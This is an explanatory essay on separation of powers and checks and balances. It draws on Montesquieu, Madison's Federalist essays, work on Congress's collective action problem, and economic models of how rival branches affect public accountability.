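# Separation of powers as a system of rival checks, and the conditions it depends on

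## What separation of powers and checks and balances mean

Separation of powers means giving the jobs of making law, carrying it out and judging cases under it to different bodies with different members. In the United States those bodies are Congress (the legislature), the president and the departments under presidential control (the executive), and the federal courts (the judiciary). "Checks and balances" refers to powers that let one body block, expose, punish or reverse what another does, as when a president vetoes a bill or a court strikes down an executive order. The two arrangements rest on different arguments, and each has existed without the other, but people often use the phrases interchangeably because the US Constitution combines them.

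### Each without the other

In *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, Vile (1998) describes separation by itself as a "pure doctrine", in which government has three agencies, each performs only its own function, and nobody belongs to more than one. The doctrine doesn't allow one agency to act on another. Even a veto would violate it, because a president who vetoes a bill takes part in legislation. Supporters of the pure doctrine thought that dividing power among several groups would be enough restraint, because no single group could then run the whole state. Vile points out that the doctrine provides no remedy when a legislature starts trying cases or an executive starts issuing laws. He gives Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 and France's of 1791 as the extreme versions, and concludes that separation alone has "uniformly failed" to support an effective and stable government.

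Strong checks can also operate without a clean division between making, executing and judging law, as they did in the Roman Republic. Polybius explained its government to Greek readers of the second century BC in *The Histories*. The consuls commanded the armies, but the Senate controlled the soldiers' food, clothing and pay, and could replace a general when his year ran out. The Senate also supplied the judges for most large civil trials. The people ratified or annulled treaties and called the consuls to account when they left office. A single tribune, an officer bound to follow the people's wishes, could stop the Senate from meeting.

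In *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy*, a 2020 lecture, Levy argues that rival power centres appear in any sufficiently complicated organisation and do not by themselves protect a person facing arrest. In Nazi Germany, for example, the SS, the Gestapo and the army competed for power and limited one another's successes. The protection comes from having one institution write the law, another enforce it, and a third, with its own staff, hold the trial.

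Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, takes the same distinction further. If the only aim were for power to check power, he argues, it would hardly matter which powers the rival bodies held, and an agency that half legislates and half judges would do as well as a court. Separation therefore needs its own justification, and he finds one in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*. Legislators who must live under the laws they pass have a reason to keep those laws tolerable. They lose that reason if they also decide whom to prosecute or convict, because they can then shift the burden onto other people. Waldron calls separation necessary for this restraint but not sufficient, since a fanatic may accept the burden of his own oppressive law, a law can single people out by race or sex, and legislators and executive officials of the same party may collude.

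The two ideas also conflict, because adding checks makes the branches less separate. Magill, in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*, describes the veto, Senate confirmation and impeachment as departures from separation. They are departures because each lets one branch intervene in another's work.

### From mixed government to Philadelphia

Political writers recommended mixing powers before anyone proposed separating them. Mixed government shared rule among the one, the few and the many, usually a monarch, a nobility and the common people. Aristotle favoured it briefly, and Polybius thought he had found it in Rome. Medieval kings arrived at something similar when they summoned nobles, and then representatives of rich towns, to get their cooperation with taxes. In England the result was a parliament in which the Crown, the Lords and the Commons acted together. Levy stresses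 that this pooled power, which is close to the opposite of separating it.

Separation of powers became a theory of its own in seventeenth-century England, after civil war had broken up the partnership of king, Lords and Commons. The University of Chicago Press' *Separation of Powers*, an introduction to a collection of founding documents, describes two early advocates who wanted it for different reasons. In 1648, Clement Walker, a member of Parliament, wanted to divide governing, legislating and judging to guard against arbitrary rule. Marchamont Nedham, writing in 1656, wanted to separate those who set policy from those who carried it out, so that the public would know whom to hold responsible when things went wrong.

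The doctrine is most closely associated with Montesquieu, a French judge and nobleman. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he observed that people with power tend to abuse it and push it as far as it will go. His remedy was an arrangement in which "power should be a check to power". He defined political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from a person's confidence in his own safety, and he described how combining the powers of government destroys it. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical ones to enforce them tyrannically. A judge who is also the legislator has arbitrary control over life and liberty, and a judge who also holds executive power can behave like an oppressor.

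Vile (1998) shows in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* that Montesquieu added active checks to the separation of powers, taking them largely from the theory of mixed government. The executive could veto legislation, and each of the two legislative chambers could reject what the other passed. The legislature could examine how officials had carried out its laws and could impeach the monarch's ministers, with the lower house accusing and the upper house judging. Montesquieu gave the courts no check over anyone. He expected judges to pronounce the words of the law and add nothing, so a court's power to strike down a statute must come from another source.

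Montesquieu also expected each check to have a social class behind it. The king, the nobles and the commons were proud and had separate interests. Levy thinks this pride was much of what made the checks effective, because nobles who were protective of their privileges would refuse a king's orders. Levy and Vile disagree about the courts. Levy reads Montesquieu as placing the highest judicial power with the nobles in the House of Lords, while Vile emphasises the juries, which represented no class. The Americans who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had read Montesquieu closely, but they had no king or nobility, so they had to hope that holding an office would itself give people a motive to defend it, as James Madison argued in the *Federalist* essays.

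The phrase "separation of powers" does not appear in the U.S. Constitution, although several state constitutions of the period stated the principle explicitly. *Checks, Not Balances* (Macey and Richardson, 2022) recounts how the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the new Constitution, complained that it neither defined each branch's powers precisely nor made them exclusive. The Constitution's defenders doubted that anyone could produce pure definitions of legislative and executive power, or that such boundaries would restrain ambitious people. According to *Checks, Not Balances*, they relied on procedural checks instead. These checks depend heavily on officeholders, because they have no effect until someone invokes them.

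### Four kinds of check

W. W. Norton's *The Separation of Powers*, a textbook chapter, lists the American checks branch by branch. Sorting the main checks by what they do shows how much harder some are to use than others.

| Kind | Power | Who holds it, and over whom |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Veto of a bill | President over Congress |
| Block | Refusal to pass a law or provide money | Congress over the president |
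| Block | Refusal to confirm an appointee or approve a treaty | Senate over the president |
| Expose | Hearings, investigations and subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) | Congress over the executive |
| Punish | Impeachment by the House of Representatives, then trial and removal by the Senate | Congress over the president, other officials and federal judges |
| Reverse | Judicial review, the power to declare a law or executive action unconstitutional | Courts over Congress and the president |
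| Reverse | Override of a veto by two-thirds of each chamber | Congress over the president |

Blocking is the easiest. The president must issue a veto, but other forms of blocking usually require only inaction. For example, the Senate can keep a nominee out of office by never voting. Exposure takes more effort and changes nothing directly. Its effect depends on what voters, prosecutors or other legislators do with the facts, and on whether witnesses cooperate. Presidents can resist such cooperation by claiming executive privilege, a right to keep conversations with close advisers confidential. Punishment is the hardest to complete because a House majority can impeach, but removal takes two-thirds of the senators present.

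Courts can reverse the other branches' actions only after the event, and only when someone with a legal grievance sues. The Constitution does not mention judicial review; Chief Justice John Marshall claimed it for the Supreme Court in 1803, in *Marbury v. Madison*. For a long time the Court seldom used it against Congress. W. W. Norton counts 84 federal statutes that the Court held unconstitutional, in whole or in part, in the century or so between the Civil War and 1970. The most significant burst came in 1935–36, when the justices invalidated 12 acts and blocked most of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Courts also have no police force or treasury of their own, and W. W. Norton lists refusing to enforce their decisions among the president's powers over the judiciary.

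### One policy and the places where it can stop

Suppose a president wants to cancel part of the debt that former students owe to the federal government. The president would ordinarily ask Congress to pass a bill. A House committee can decline to take it up, and the full House can vote it down. If it passes the House, the Senate can block it in the same two ways. If the two chambers pass different versions and cannot agree on a single text, the bill dies. If Congress had proposed the cancellation instead, the president could veto the bill, and its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

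A law still faces checks after the president signs it. Congress can refuse to fund its administration. The Senate must confirm the head of the department in charge, and committees can summon that person to explain delays, errors or favouritism. Anyone with a sufficient legal injury can sue, and the courts can strike the law down. A later Congress can repeal it.

President Joe Biden, a Democrat, tried to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt by executive action, without asking Congress for a new law. That left the courts as the remaining check, and the Supreme Court struck the plan down in 2023. President Donald Trump, a Republican, had used a similar method in his first term, when he declared a national emergency at the southern border and diverted money from the defence budget to start building a wall. The Democratic-controlled House voted to end the emergency, and so did the Senate,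 where some members of the Republican majority voted against the president. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him fell short of two-thirds, so the emergency remained in effect.

In both cases the president's first move changed the effect of congressional inaction. Congress can stop a policy that needs a bill by doing nothing, but when the president acts alone, doing nothing lets the policy through. Legislation to stop it then needs a majority in both chambers and, if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each.

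### Who holds the majorities

In practice, the majority party controls most of the checks in Congress. It chairs the committees that issue subpoenas, decides what comes to a vote, and has enough votes to impeach or to reject a nominee. Political scientists therefore distinguish unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and both chambers, from divided government, in which the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber. Barack Obama, a Democrat, faced divided government for the last six of his eight years as president.

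Trump's first term included both unified and divided government. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress after the 2016 elections, though quarrels inside the party still sank major bills. Democrats won the House in 2018 and opened a series of investigations. Trump ordered officials not to testify, and the dispute moved to the courts. The House then impeached him for pressing Ukraine to investigate Biden, a political rival, and the Republican Senate acquitted him. The president and the Constitution were the same before and after 2018, but control of the House had changed, and with it the use of subpoenas and impeachment. Party loyalty, which later sections examine, seems the likely explanation.

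Americans elect a president separately from Congress and for a fixed term. In a parliamentary system such as Canada's or Britain's, voters elect the legislature, and the party or coalition with a majority there supplies the prime minister and cabinet, who stay in office only while the legislature supports them. The executive and the legislature therefore share members. Montesquieu warned that liberty would end if the executive were drawn from the legislature, but parliamentary countries have fared better than he predicted. Levy counts Britain, Canada and New Zealand as constitutional states because he considers the indispensable minimum to be a judiciary independent of the other two branches and an executive that must answer to the law.

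Unlike Congress, a parliament can also dismiss the government by withdrawing its confidence, without proving any offence. Levy notes that this has happened far more often than the impeachment and removal of presidents. But a prime minister with a majority can fall this way only if members of the governing side defect, which their colleagues will treat as betrayal. Members are more likely to defect when their leader is about to lose them an election than when the leader is breaking the law. Prime ministers can also suspend a sitting of parliament when a serious challenge approaches. A majority government in a parliament therefore largely resembles unified government in Washington, although its leader is easier to remove.

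Polybius wrote that each part of the Roman state could counteract or cooperate with the others "if they wish", and checks and balances still depend on that willingness. Montesquieu seems to have worried about this too. According to *The Spirit of Separate Powers in Montesquieu* (2009), he admired the legal separation in England's constitution but feared that the "extreme" spirit of liberty among the English could undermine it. More recently, Magill has argued that a branch has no single will because it is made up of people and offices with differing incentives. A senator may care about the Senate's authority, but also about a party, a state and the next election.

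Willingness to check is not enough, because a check can stop a sound policy as easily as an abuse, and an opposition party may investigate an innocent president as eagerly as a guilty one. Levy thinks the public has learned to discount opposition investigations as ordinary partisanship even when they have merit. The system therefore depends on conditions that lead officeholders to use their formal powers as checks and to use them well.

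## Madison's argument that ambition can check ambition

In early 1788, James Madison argued that a constitution could make officeholders willing to check one another without relying on their good character. He made the case in numbers 47 to 51 of *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays in which he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay urged New Yorkers to ratify the proposed Constitution. All three wrote as Publius. Both Madison and Hamilton claimed number 51, but evidence inside the essay points to Madison.

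*Federalist 47* answers the Anti-Federalist complaint that the Constitution mixed the powers of the branches. Madison agreed that putting all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was the definition of tyranny, even if the people holding it were elected. But he thought Montesquieu objected only when the same person or body held the whole power of two branches. Britain's king could veto laws, and the American states let their branches overlap too. Madison concluded that some overlap was acceptable, then turned to what would stop one branch from absorbing the rest.

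### The premises

1. Written limits fail on their own (*Federalist 48*). Madison called them "parchment barriers", and his evidence came from states whose constitutions had declared the powers separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, complained that its legislature had decided cases that belonged to the courts and had got into the habit of directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an elected Council of Censors reviewed the government's record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had repeatedly violated the constitution.

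2. Asking the people to settle disputes between branches also fails (*Federalist 49* and *50*). Jefferson had proposed a convention whenever two of the three branches called for one. Madison thought that frequent conventions would weaken respect for the constitution and inflame the public. Legislators, who were numerous and well known at home, would probably win most of the seats and then judge their own conduct. Conventions at fixed intervals had a different problem. If one met soon after an abuse, the same partisans would attend, and if it met long afterwards, the distant prospect would restrain nobody. Pennsylvania's council had included leading participants in the disputes under review, and its members split into the same two camps on vote after vote.

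3. Officers need both the power to resist and a reason to use it (*Federalist 51*). Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, wanted those who run each branch to have "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". A veto is useless if the president is afraid to use it, and a determined president without a veto can only protest.

4. The officer's own interest must depend on the rights of the office (*Federalist 51*). If a president who loses the power to appoint officials also loses personal influence, he will fight to keep that power. Madison accepted that this was an unflattering view of human nature, but thought government itself was too, since angels would not need one. He added that people already used the technique in lesser offices, where they arranged posts so that each holder could check another.

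5. Each branch needs its own source of appointment and secure pay (*Federalist 51*). Strictly, the people would choose the members of every branch through separate channels. Madison made an exception for judges because the job requires special qualifications, and because judges who hold office permanently soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He allowed no such exception for pay, since officers who rely on another branch for their salaries are independent in name only. The Constitution accordingly bars Congress from changing a president's salary during the term and from reducing a judge's.

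6. Defence must match the danger (*Federalist 51*). Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in any republic, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers that had as little in common as possible. In 1788 this meant a House that voters would elect every two years and a Senate that state legislatures would choose for six-year terms. The president, as the weaker party, needed extra protection. But an absolute veto was risky, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. Madison suggested a link between the president and the weaker chamber as a substitute, so that the Senate would help defend the president's rights.

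Madison concluded that officers who defended their own positions would also defend the boundaries between the branches, and so protect the public's rights. Law & Liberty's *Why Congress Cedes Power to the Administrative State* compares this to the invisible hand of the market, where competition makes profit-seeking firms serve customers. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. Jacobin's *How the Constitution’s Framers Got It Wrong* (2025) points out that Madison mocked writers who relied on the "better motives" of politicians, whereas political scientists often say that unwritten norms hold the Constitution together.

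Madison did not think that rivalry between the branches was enough. He called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and described the rivalry as one of several "auxiliary precautions". His objections to conventions are consistent with this view, because voters in an election decide whether to keep an officeholder, while in a convention they would have to rule on a constitutional dispute as each side campaigned for their support.

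Madison's argument in *Federalist 51* also depends on an assumption about society. He expected a country as large as the United States to contain so many interests and religious sects that a majority could seldom unite for any purpose other than justice and the general good. If he was right, a single group would rarely control the House, the Senate and the presidency at once and use them against everyone else. Separate offices alone do not prevent this, because the same coalition can win all of them.

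### Does an officer's interest follow the office?

Madison said little about how officeholders would come to identify their own interests with those of their office. He could point to powers worth defending, but a legislator might lose little personally if Congress lost one of them. The National Constitution Center's *Revisiting and Restoring Madison’s American Congress* observes that giving Congress dozens of powers did not guarantee that lawmakers would use them. Madison himself had similarly worried that a president would be too timid to use an absolute veto.

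Daryl Levinson, a law professor, attacked the connection in "Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law" (2005). He criticized constitutional lawyers for tending to picture each branch as an empire-builder that takes as much power as it can. He argued that individual officials make the decisions, and that elected officials mostly want votes and particular policies. A more powerful branch may or may not help them get either. For example, a given pollution limit cleans rivers equally well whether Congress or an agency sets it. A senator who wants cleaner rivers therefore has a reason to give the agency that power if it is likely to set stricter limits.

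The comparison with markets also fails here because the owner of a firm keeps its profits, while a legislator owns no share of Congress's power and keeps none of it after losing an election.

Research on what legislators want mostly supports Levinson. *The Law of Legislative Representation* cites two classic accounts. David Mayhew, in 1974, described members of Congress as "single-minded seekers of reelection", and Richard Fenno, in 1973, listed the goals of House members as re-election, influence within the House, and good public policy. Neither account includes the power of Congress as a goal. The closest is influence within the House, because chairing a committee is of little use if the executive can ignore it. Committee chairs and party leaders should therefore have a stronger motive than ordinary members to defend the power of Congress in the way Madison expected.

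In the 1990s, politicians in both branches gave up power when it suited them. A Republican Congress passed the Line Item Veto Act in 1996, which let the president cancel individual spending items after signing a bill. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was the first president to use it, and Congress regained the power only when the Supreme Court struck down the act in 1998. Clinton had made a similar concession in 1994, when he renewed a law that let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate the executive, and Kenneth Starr later used that office to investigate him.

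Presidents fit Madison's theory better than legislators do. Devins (2009), in *Presidential Unilateralism and Political Polarization*, argues that a president's personal interests often coincide with those of the presidency, because acting without Congress delivers a policy and expands what the office can do. A president can therefore increase the power of the office without caring about that power for its own sake. When Congress didn't pass Clinton's health care reforms, he issued directives that included a patients' bill of rights for federal employees. George W. Bush set up a White House office to involve religious groups in social programmes after Congress didn't pass his plan to do so.

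Some officials do seem to care about an institution for its own sake. In 2004 John Ashcroft, Bush's attorney general, refused from a hospital bed to reauthorise a surveillance programme that he considered legally flawed. In 2011 senior lawyers in the Defense and Justice Departments told Barack Obama that he needed approval from Congress to continue air strikes in Libya. These officials defended their departments' legal judgement against the president who had appointed them. The examples from Congress are older. The political scientist Eric Schickler examined 42 changes to the way Congress worked between 1889 and 1990, and found that a wish to strengthen Congress or one of its chambers had contributed to at least nine of them. One was a 1946 law that reduced the number of committees to improve supervision of a growing executive, although this deprived many members of a desirable post. Such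 loyalty seems too irregular to provide the check that Madison expected from it, especially in Congress.

### The collective action problem

Even members of Congress who care about its power have a reason to let others defend it. Suppose winning a dispute with the president is worth 100 units to Congress, and its 535 members share the benefit equally. Each member's share is 100 ÷ 535, or about 0.19 units. Suppose also that Congress can win if 50 members each accept a personal loss of 1 unit, such as a lost donor or less time with their constituents.

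Congress would gain 100 units and the members who fought would give up 50 in total, so the fight is worthwhile for the group. But each of the 50 members who fought would end up 0.81 worse off, while each of the other 485 would gain 0.19 for doing nothing. Self-interested members would all wait for others to volunteer, and the president would win. The result would be the same even if one member's effort could decide the dispute, because that member would still give up 1 to receive 0.19. Devins quotes the political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell, who describe lawmakers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which all would benefit from defending Congress together, but each does better by attending to local voters.

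A short formula shows what could change this. Let *V* be the value of the victory to the branch, *n* the number of people who share it, and *p* the probability that one member's effort makes the difference. Let *c* be the personal cost of that effort and *b* any private reward for it, such as publicity or votes. A self-interested member will act if

*b* + *p* × (*V* ÷ *n*) > *c*

In the example, *V* is 100, *n* is 535 and *c* is 1. Even if *p* is 1, the private reward has to be worth more than 0.81. If the member's effort is unlikely to matter, the reward has to cover nearly the whole cost.

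The branches also differ in how many people share the benefit of a victory. A president shares power with nobody, so a victory worth 100 to the presidency is worth 100 to the president. Nine Supreme Court justices would get about 11 each. Congress has by far the worst problem, although assuming an equal split exaggerates it somewhat. A committee chair who gained 2 of the 100 units would give up 1 to secure the victory without any further reward. Parties can also organise members to act together, but they do so for the party's purposes, which may not include defending Congress.

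Congress has rarely resisted presidents' executive orders. Devins reports that presidents issued about 1,000 of them between 1973 and 1998. Members of Congress challenged 37, and only three challenges led to legislation. These figures are consistent with the collective action problem, but they don't measure its size. Many orders are routine, a majority in Congress may have liked others, and presidents may have held back orders they expected Congress to overturn. The president's veto also makes it hard for a challenge to succeed, even when members are willing to act.

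### How giving up power can help a legislator

The example above assumes that members would at least like Congress to win. Sometimes they are better off if it loses, because holding a power also means taking the blame for how it is used. Members can shift that blame to someone else through delegation, in which Congress passes a law authorising an agency to make binding rules.

Members of Congress can benefit from leaving decisions to an agency. Suppose Congress wants cleaner air. If the law sets an emissions limit that forces a factory to close, every member who voted for it has to answer to the workers. If the law instead tells an agency to choose a safe limit, members can take credit for the clean air, criticise the agency for the closure, and even help the workers complain to it.

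War creates a similar temptation. According to Devins, most members of Congress would rather go along with a president's military action than risk being accused of obstructing a necessary one. They can then say they supported the operation if it goes well, or blame the president for starting it if it goes badly.

The House sometimes goes to some trouble to avoid a decision. The National Emergencies Act gives it a deadline for considering a proposal to end an emergency. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Is Weak by Choice. Can It Change?*, describes a vote in April 2025 in which the House resolved that no day until the end of September would count as a "calendar day" under the Act for the emergency that President Trump had declared in order to impose tariffs. It extended the period that September. This kept opponents from using the deadline to force a vote, and it saved Republican members from having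 to choose between opposing Trump and taking responsibility for the tariffs.

Even a Congress that was jealous of its power would delegate a great deal, because it has neither the time nor the expertise to write thousands of technical rules. Delegation therefore does not prove that legislators are indifferent to power. An opinion article in The Cannon Online argues that delegation allows Congress to "hide its power" in the executive bureaucracy. Members who can still influence an agency through its budget and through hearings may keep much of the power while avoiding most of the blame. Delegation also makes it harder for voters to tell who is responsible for a decision, which is the problem that Marchamont Nedham had hoped separation would prevent.

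### Competition for public trust

In *Congress's Constitution* (2017), the law professor Josh Chafetz gives a different reason for Congress to defend itself. He argues that the Constitution's text, history and court precedents leave much of the boundary between the branches unsettled. Officials settle it for a time by arguing, bargaining and using their powers in front of the public. A branch that performs well in these disputes earns trust, which Chafetz defines as support that survives unpopular decisions, and this gives it more freedom to act and so more power. Because a branch that overreaches will lose trust, each has a reason to use its powers judiciously.

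In the budget dispute of 1995–96, for example, Republicans in Congress refused to fund parts of the government on terms that Clinton would accept, and much of it shut down. Congress had a strong legal position, since the executive cannot spend money without its approval. But the public mostly blamed the Republicans, who eventually gave way. Congress had used the same power under Nixon in the 1970s with much more public support.

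Chafetz thinks Congress has more of these tools than people usually notice. He studies its control over money and executive staff and its power to hold people in contempt. He also covers less obvious powers, such as members' immunity for what they say in debate and each chamber's control of its own rules and discipline. He sees nothing in the Constitution that requires Congress to be weaker than the president.

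Huq (2018) reviews Chafetz's book in *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, praising its history but considering its theory optimistic. Chafetz expects the competition for trust to moderate officials and to keep the whole system dependent on the will of the people. Huq argues that any theory of the separation of powers first has to explain what motivates officials. Those who follow the law will behave differently from those who act out of party ambition, loyalty to an institution or a wish to protect their turf.

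By that standard, Chafetz explains how Congress can win a dispute better than he explains why a particular member would join it. As Huq describes the theory, the public trusts individual officials, but the resulting power belongs to institutions. Trust in a member does not always strengthen Congress. Fenno noticed that members run for re-election by running against Congress, so a representative can be popular at home partly for insulting it. Trust in Congress as a whole is another benefit that all 535 members share, so the collective action problem returns. The theory works best when voters reward individual members for standing up for Congress.

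Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two other law professors, argue that Madison was wrong about ambition, and that elections and public opinion now restrain presidents more effectively than legislators or courts do. They think this is desirable because the executive is better informed. Huq objects that they compare an ideal, rational president with Congress and the courts as they are. Executive agencies have blind spots too, and voters who rely on the executive for their information may not discover its mistakes.

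### When Congress defended itself

Congress took back a good deal of power in the 1970s, and this episode offers evidence of what motivated its members. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, faced Democratic majorities in both chambers. He refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, a practice called impoundment, and like Lyndon Johnson before him he claimed very broad authority to wage war in Southeast Asia. His attorney general told Congress that executive privilege could cover the testimony and documents of every executive branch employee, even in an impeachment inquiry.

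Devins describes three of the laws that followed.

| Law | What it did | Senate vote | House vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Aimed to give Congress a say before and during military action | 75–20 | 238–123 |
| Impoundment Control Act, 1974 | Made presidents seek approval from Congress before cancelling spending | No votes against | 6 votes against |
| Ethics in Government Act, 1978 | Created the independent counsel and gave Congress its own lawyer | 74–5 | 370–23 |

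Devins attributes these laws to both "will" and "way". Members had the will because the Vietnam War and Watergate had made presidential power unpopular, so they could win votes by limiting it. In the formula, the private reward *b* had risen above the cost. After Nixon fired Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, 33 House members who had opposed the War Powers Resolution voted to override Nixon's veto of it, which supports this explanation.

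Members of Congress could act against President Nixon because the parties were much less polarized than they later became. Liberal Republicans and conservative southern Democrats pulled both parties towards the centre, and committee staff often worked for members of both. When the House Judiciary Committee considered impeachment, seven of its 17 Republicans voted for charges against Nixon, a fellow Republican, before the most damaging White House tapes came out.

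Partisanship may explain part of this, since the Democrats who controlled Congress had an interest in weakening Nixon. But it can't easily explain the near-unanimous vote on impoundment, or the Ethics in Government Act, which passed under Jimmy Carter, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. The laws also proved easier to pass than to enforce. In 2011, for example, Obama continued the air strikes in Libya beyond the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the law.

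The episode shows that a Congress of 535 members can overcome its collective action problem, but it supports Levinson at least as much as Madison. Members defended their branch when voters rewarded them for it. Their motive therefore came largely from dependence on voters, the "primary" control that rivalry between the branches was supposed to supplement. Devins doubts that a polarized Congress could do the same.

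Madison expected the main danger to come from the legislature, which he warned in *Federalist 48* was drawing all power into its "impetuous vortex". Critics today, the Hoover Institution notes, tend to complain that Congress is too weak. Madison's principle that the defence should match the danger can still hold, but the particular defences he proposed may not. Dividing the legislature into two chambers makes sense when it is the main threat, but if the president is the main threat, the division gives the president's allies two places to stop Congress from responding.

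### The conditions the argument needs

One body can check another as Madison described only if five conditions hold. These conditions make resistance to an abuse more likely, but they don't guarantee that a check will stop only bad policies.

1. The checking body needs means. It must be able to block, expose, punish or reverse what the other body does, and it must be able to do so in time. A power that requires two-thirds of both chambers may exist on paper and still be unavailable whenever the president has a loyal minority.

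2. The people who control the check need a motive. They must gain something personally by using it, and the gain must exceed the cost to them. Holding the office may provide this for a president, but most legislators seem to need a further reward from voters or colleagues.

3. The two bodies need conflicting interests, at least over the abuse in question. An ambitious House leader may gain more by helping a president than by resisting one. Huq quotes a later article in which Levinson complains that Madison never explained why branches would compete "rather than cooperate or collude". Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" that competition between parties largely determines which they do.

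4. The checking body needs independence, meaning that the other body cannot control its members' appointment, pay or dismissal. This is different from having conflicting interests. An inspector whom the president can fire may badly want to expose waste but not dare to. A House majority from the president's party doesn't depend on the president for its seats or salaries, but may want the same things.

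5. The public must be able to judge. Voters need to find out what happened, work out who was responsible and tell a justified check from mere obstruction. They also have to care enough to reward the first and punish the second. If they support whatever their own side does, ambitious politicians will learn to do the same.

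## When a second decision-maker protects the public

Madison explained why rival officeholders might restrain one another, but he didn't calculate how much the public would gain. Economists have since built models that do. In these models, adding a second decision-maker can make the public better off, worse off, or no better off than with one. The outcome depends mostly on whether either decision-maker can act alone and whether the two can strike a bargain.

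### One budget under four arrangements

In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), Persson, Roland and Tabellini compare a constitution to an incomplete contract. The constitution assigns powers but cannot specify every decision in advance, so officials can use public money for themselves. Voters can punish them only by refusing to re-elect them.

In a hypothetical budget, a government raises 100 units a year, which officials can spend on public services or divert to themselves. Voters see how much service they receive and re-elect officials who meet a standard the voters set beforehand.

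If one official controls a budget of 100 and values staying in office at 60, that official can take all 100 and lose the next election. To make restraint equally attractive, voters must let the official take 40, because 40 plus an office worth 60 equals 100. The public then gets the remaining 60 in services. If voters insisted on 61, the official would do better to take everything and leave office.

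Suppose an executive and a legislature now share the job, and each can draw on the treasury without the other's consent. They also split the rewards of office, so re-election is worth 30 to each. If each diverts 35 and is re-elected, the executive ends up with 65. It could instead take the 65 that the legislature leaves in the treasury and lose office, which would give it the same total. The same is true of the legislature, so each is just willing to hold back, but neither would accept a stricter standard. Together they divert 70, and the public gets only 30. Economists call this a common-pool problem, in which restraint by one user leaves more for the other to take. Persson and his co-authors warn in a companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, that separating powers can harm voters in this way.

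The public does much better if the executive and the legislature must both sign every payment. If the executive wants 50 for itself and the legislature signs, services fall below the voters' standard, and the legislature loses an office worth 30 and gets nothing in return. The legislature therefore refuses, and the executive refuses the legislature's requests for the same reason. Voters can then insist on the full 100 in services. Persson and colleagues attribute the benefit of checks to the combination of conflicting interests between the two bodies and the need for both to agree on policy.

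Collusion between the two bodies undoes the gain. If they agree to take all 100 and share it equally, each gets 50, which is more than the 30 its office is worth. To prevent this, voters have to let each body divert 20, so that the office and the diverted money are together worth 50. Services fall back to 60, the same as under a single official.

| Arrangement | Diverted | Left for services |
|---|---|---|
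| One official decides | 40 | 60 |
| Two bodies, each able to spend alone | 70 | 30 |
| Two bodies that must agree and cannot bargain | 0 | 100 |
| Two bodies that must agree and collude | 40 | 60 |

Neither body would gain from colluding if each valued re-election at more than 50. Collusion is also hard to arrange because no court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so each side has to trust the other to keep it. Separate branches usually overcome that distrust through shared party membership. Parliamentary systems face the problem directly because the legislature chooses the executive, so the companion paper treats rules of appointment as a safeguard against collusion.

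The example makes the two-signature rule look better than it is by assuming that services continue while the two bodies argue. In the American budget dispute of 1995–96, much of the government shut down. A body that can threaten a shutdown may be able to get a share of the money in return for signing.

### What voters can do with two branches

Voters usually know less than they do in the budget example, where they know exactly how much service they should get. Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010), in *Complementary Constraints*, consider voters who can see how a policy turned out but not whether it was a sensible choice at the time or whether the president had a private reason for it. Their main example is military intervention.

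In a simple example of this difficulty, voters want an intervention only if it is more likely to succeed than to fail, but they suspect that the president gains the equivalent of about 1 unit of public support from intervening, whatever the outcome. To compensate, they give the president 1 unit of support for a success and take away 3 for a failure. If they have guessed the bias correctly, the president will intervene only when the chance of success is above 50%, as they wish.

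If they have guessed wrong, the same rule produces mistakes. A president with no private gain will reject every intervention with less than a 75% chance of success, including many that voters would want. A president with a private gain of 2 will intervene whenever the chance of success is above 25%.

When the president needs Congress to agree, Congress screens out some bad interventions. Voters can then punish failure less severely, which makes an unbiased president less timid. They can also reward or punish members of Congress as well as the president. Nzelibe and Stephenson conclude that a second branch does not necessarily produce gridlock, because Congress blocks some proposals but the president also makes more of them.

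This gives presidents a reason to seek approval that they don't strictly need. Devins described members of Congress going along with military action to avoid blame, and many people would think a president who asks Congress to vote is spreading the blame too. Nzelibe and Stephenson think such behaviour may be a sign that voters are using rewards and punishments well, by going easier on a president who let Congress screen the decision.

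Nzelibe and Stephenson go further and argue that voters do best when approval is optional. Voters can then support a president to one degree after a joint decision and to another after a unilateral one, which gives them a third way to influence the president. In the budget example, by contrast, letting a body spend alone was the worst arrangement. The results differ because voters in Nzelibe and Stephenson's model can see how officials reached a decision and punish a president for acting alone. They acknowledge that each additional participant makes it harder for voters to tell who was responsible, and that beyond some point this confusion could outweigh the benefit.

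### Why voters may choose to remove checks

Officials who cannot divert money on their own can be bribed for less. The single official in the budget example can take 100 without anyone's help, so a lobby that wants the whole budget has to pay at least 100 and makes no profit. Under the two-signature rule, each body would lose only its office, worth 30. A lobby could bribe both for slightly more than 60 and collect 100.

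*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) models this problem in countries with weak institutions. A poor majority first votes on whether the constitution should contain checks, then elects a president and a legislator. Both politicians care about their own gains and the income of the group they come from. Without checks, the president sets taxes, decides how much to redistribute to the poor, and keeps a share of the revenue. With checks, the president still sets taxes and redistribution, but the legislator decides who gets any money set aside for politicians and would keep it all. The president therefore sets none aside, and all the revenue goes to the poor.

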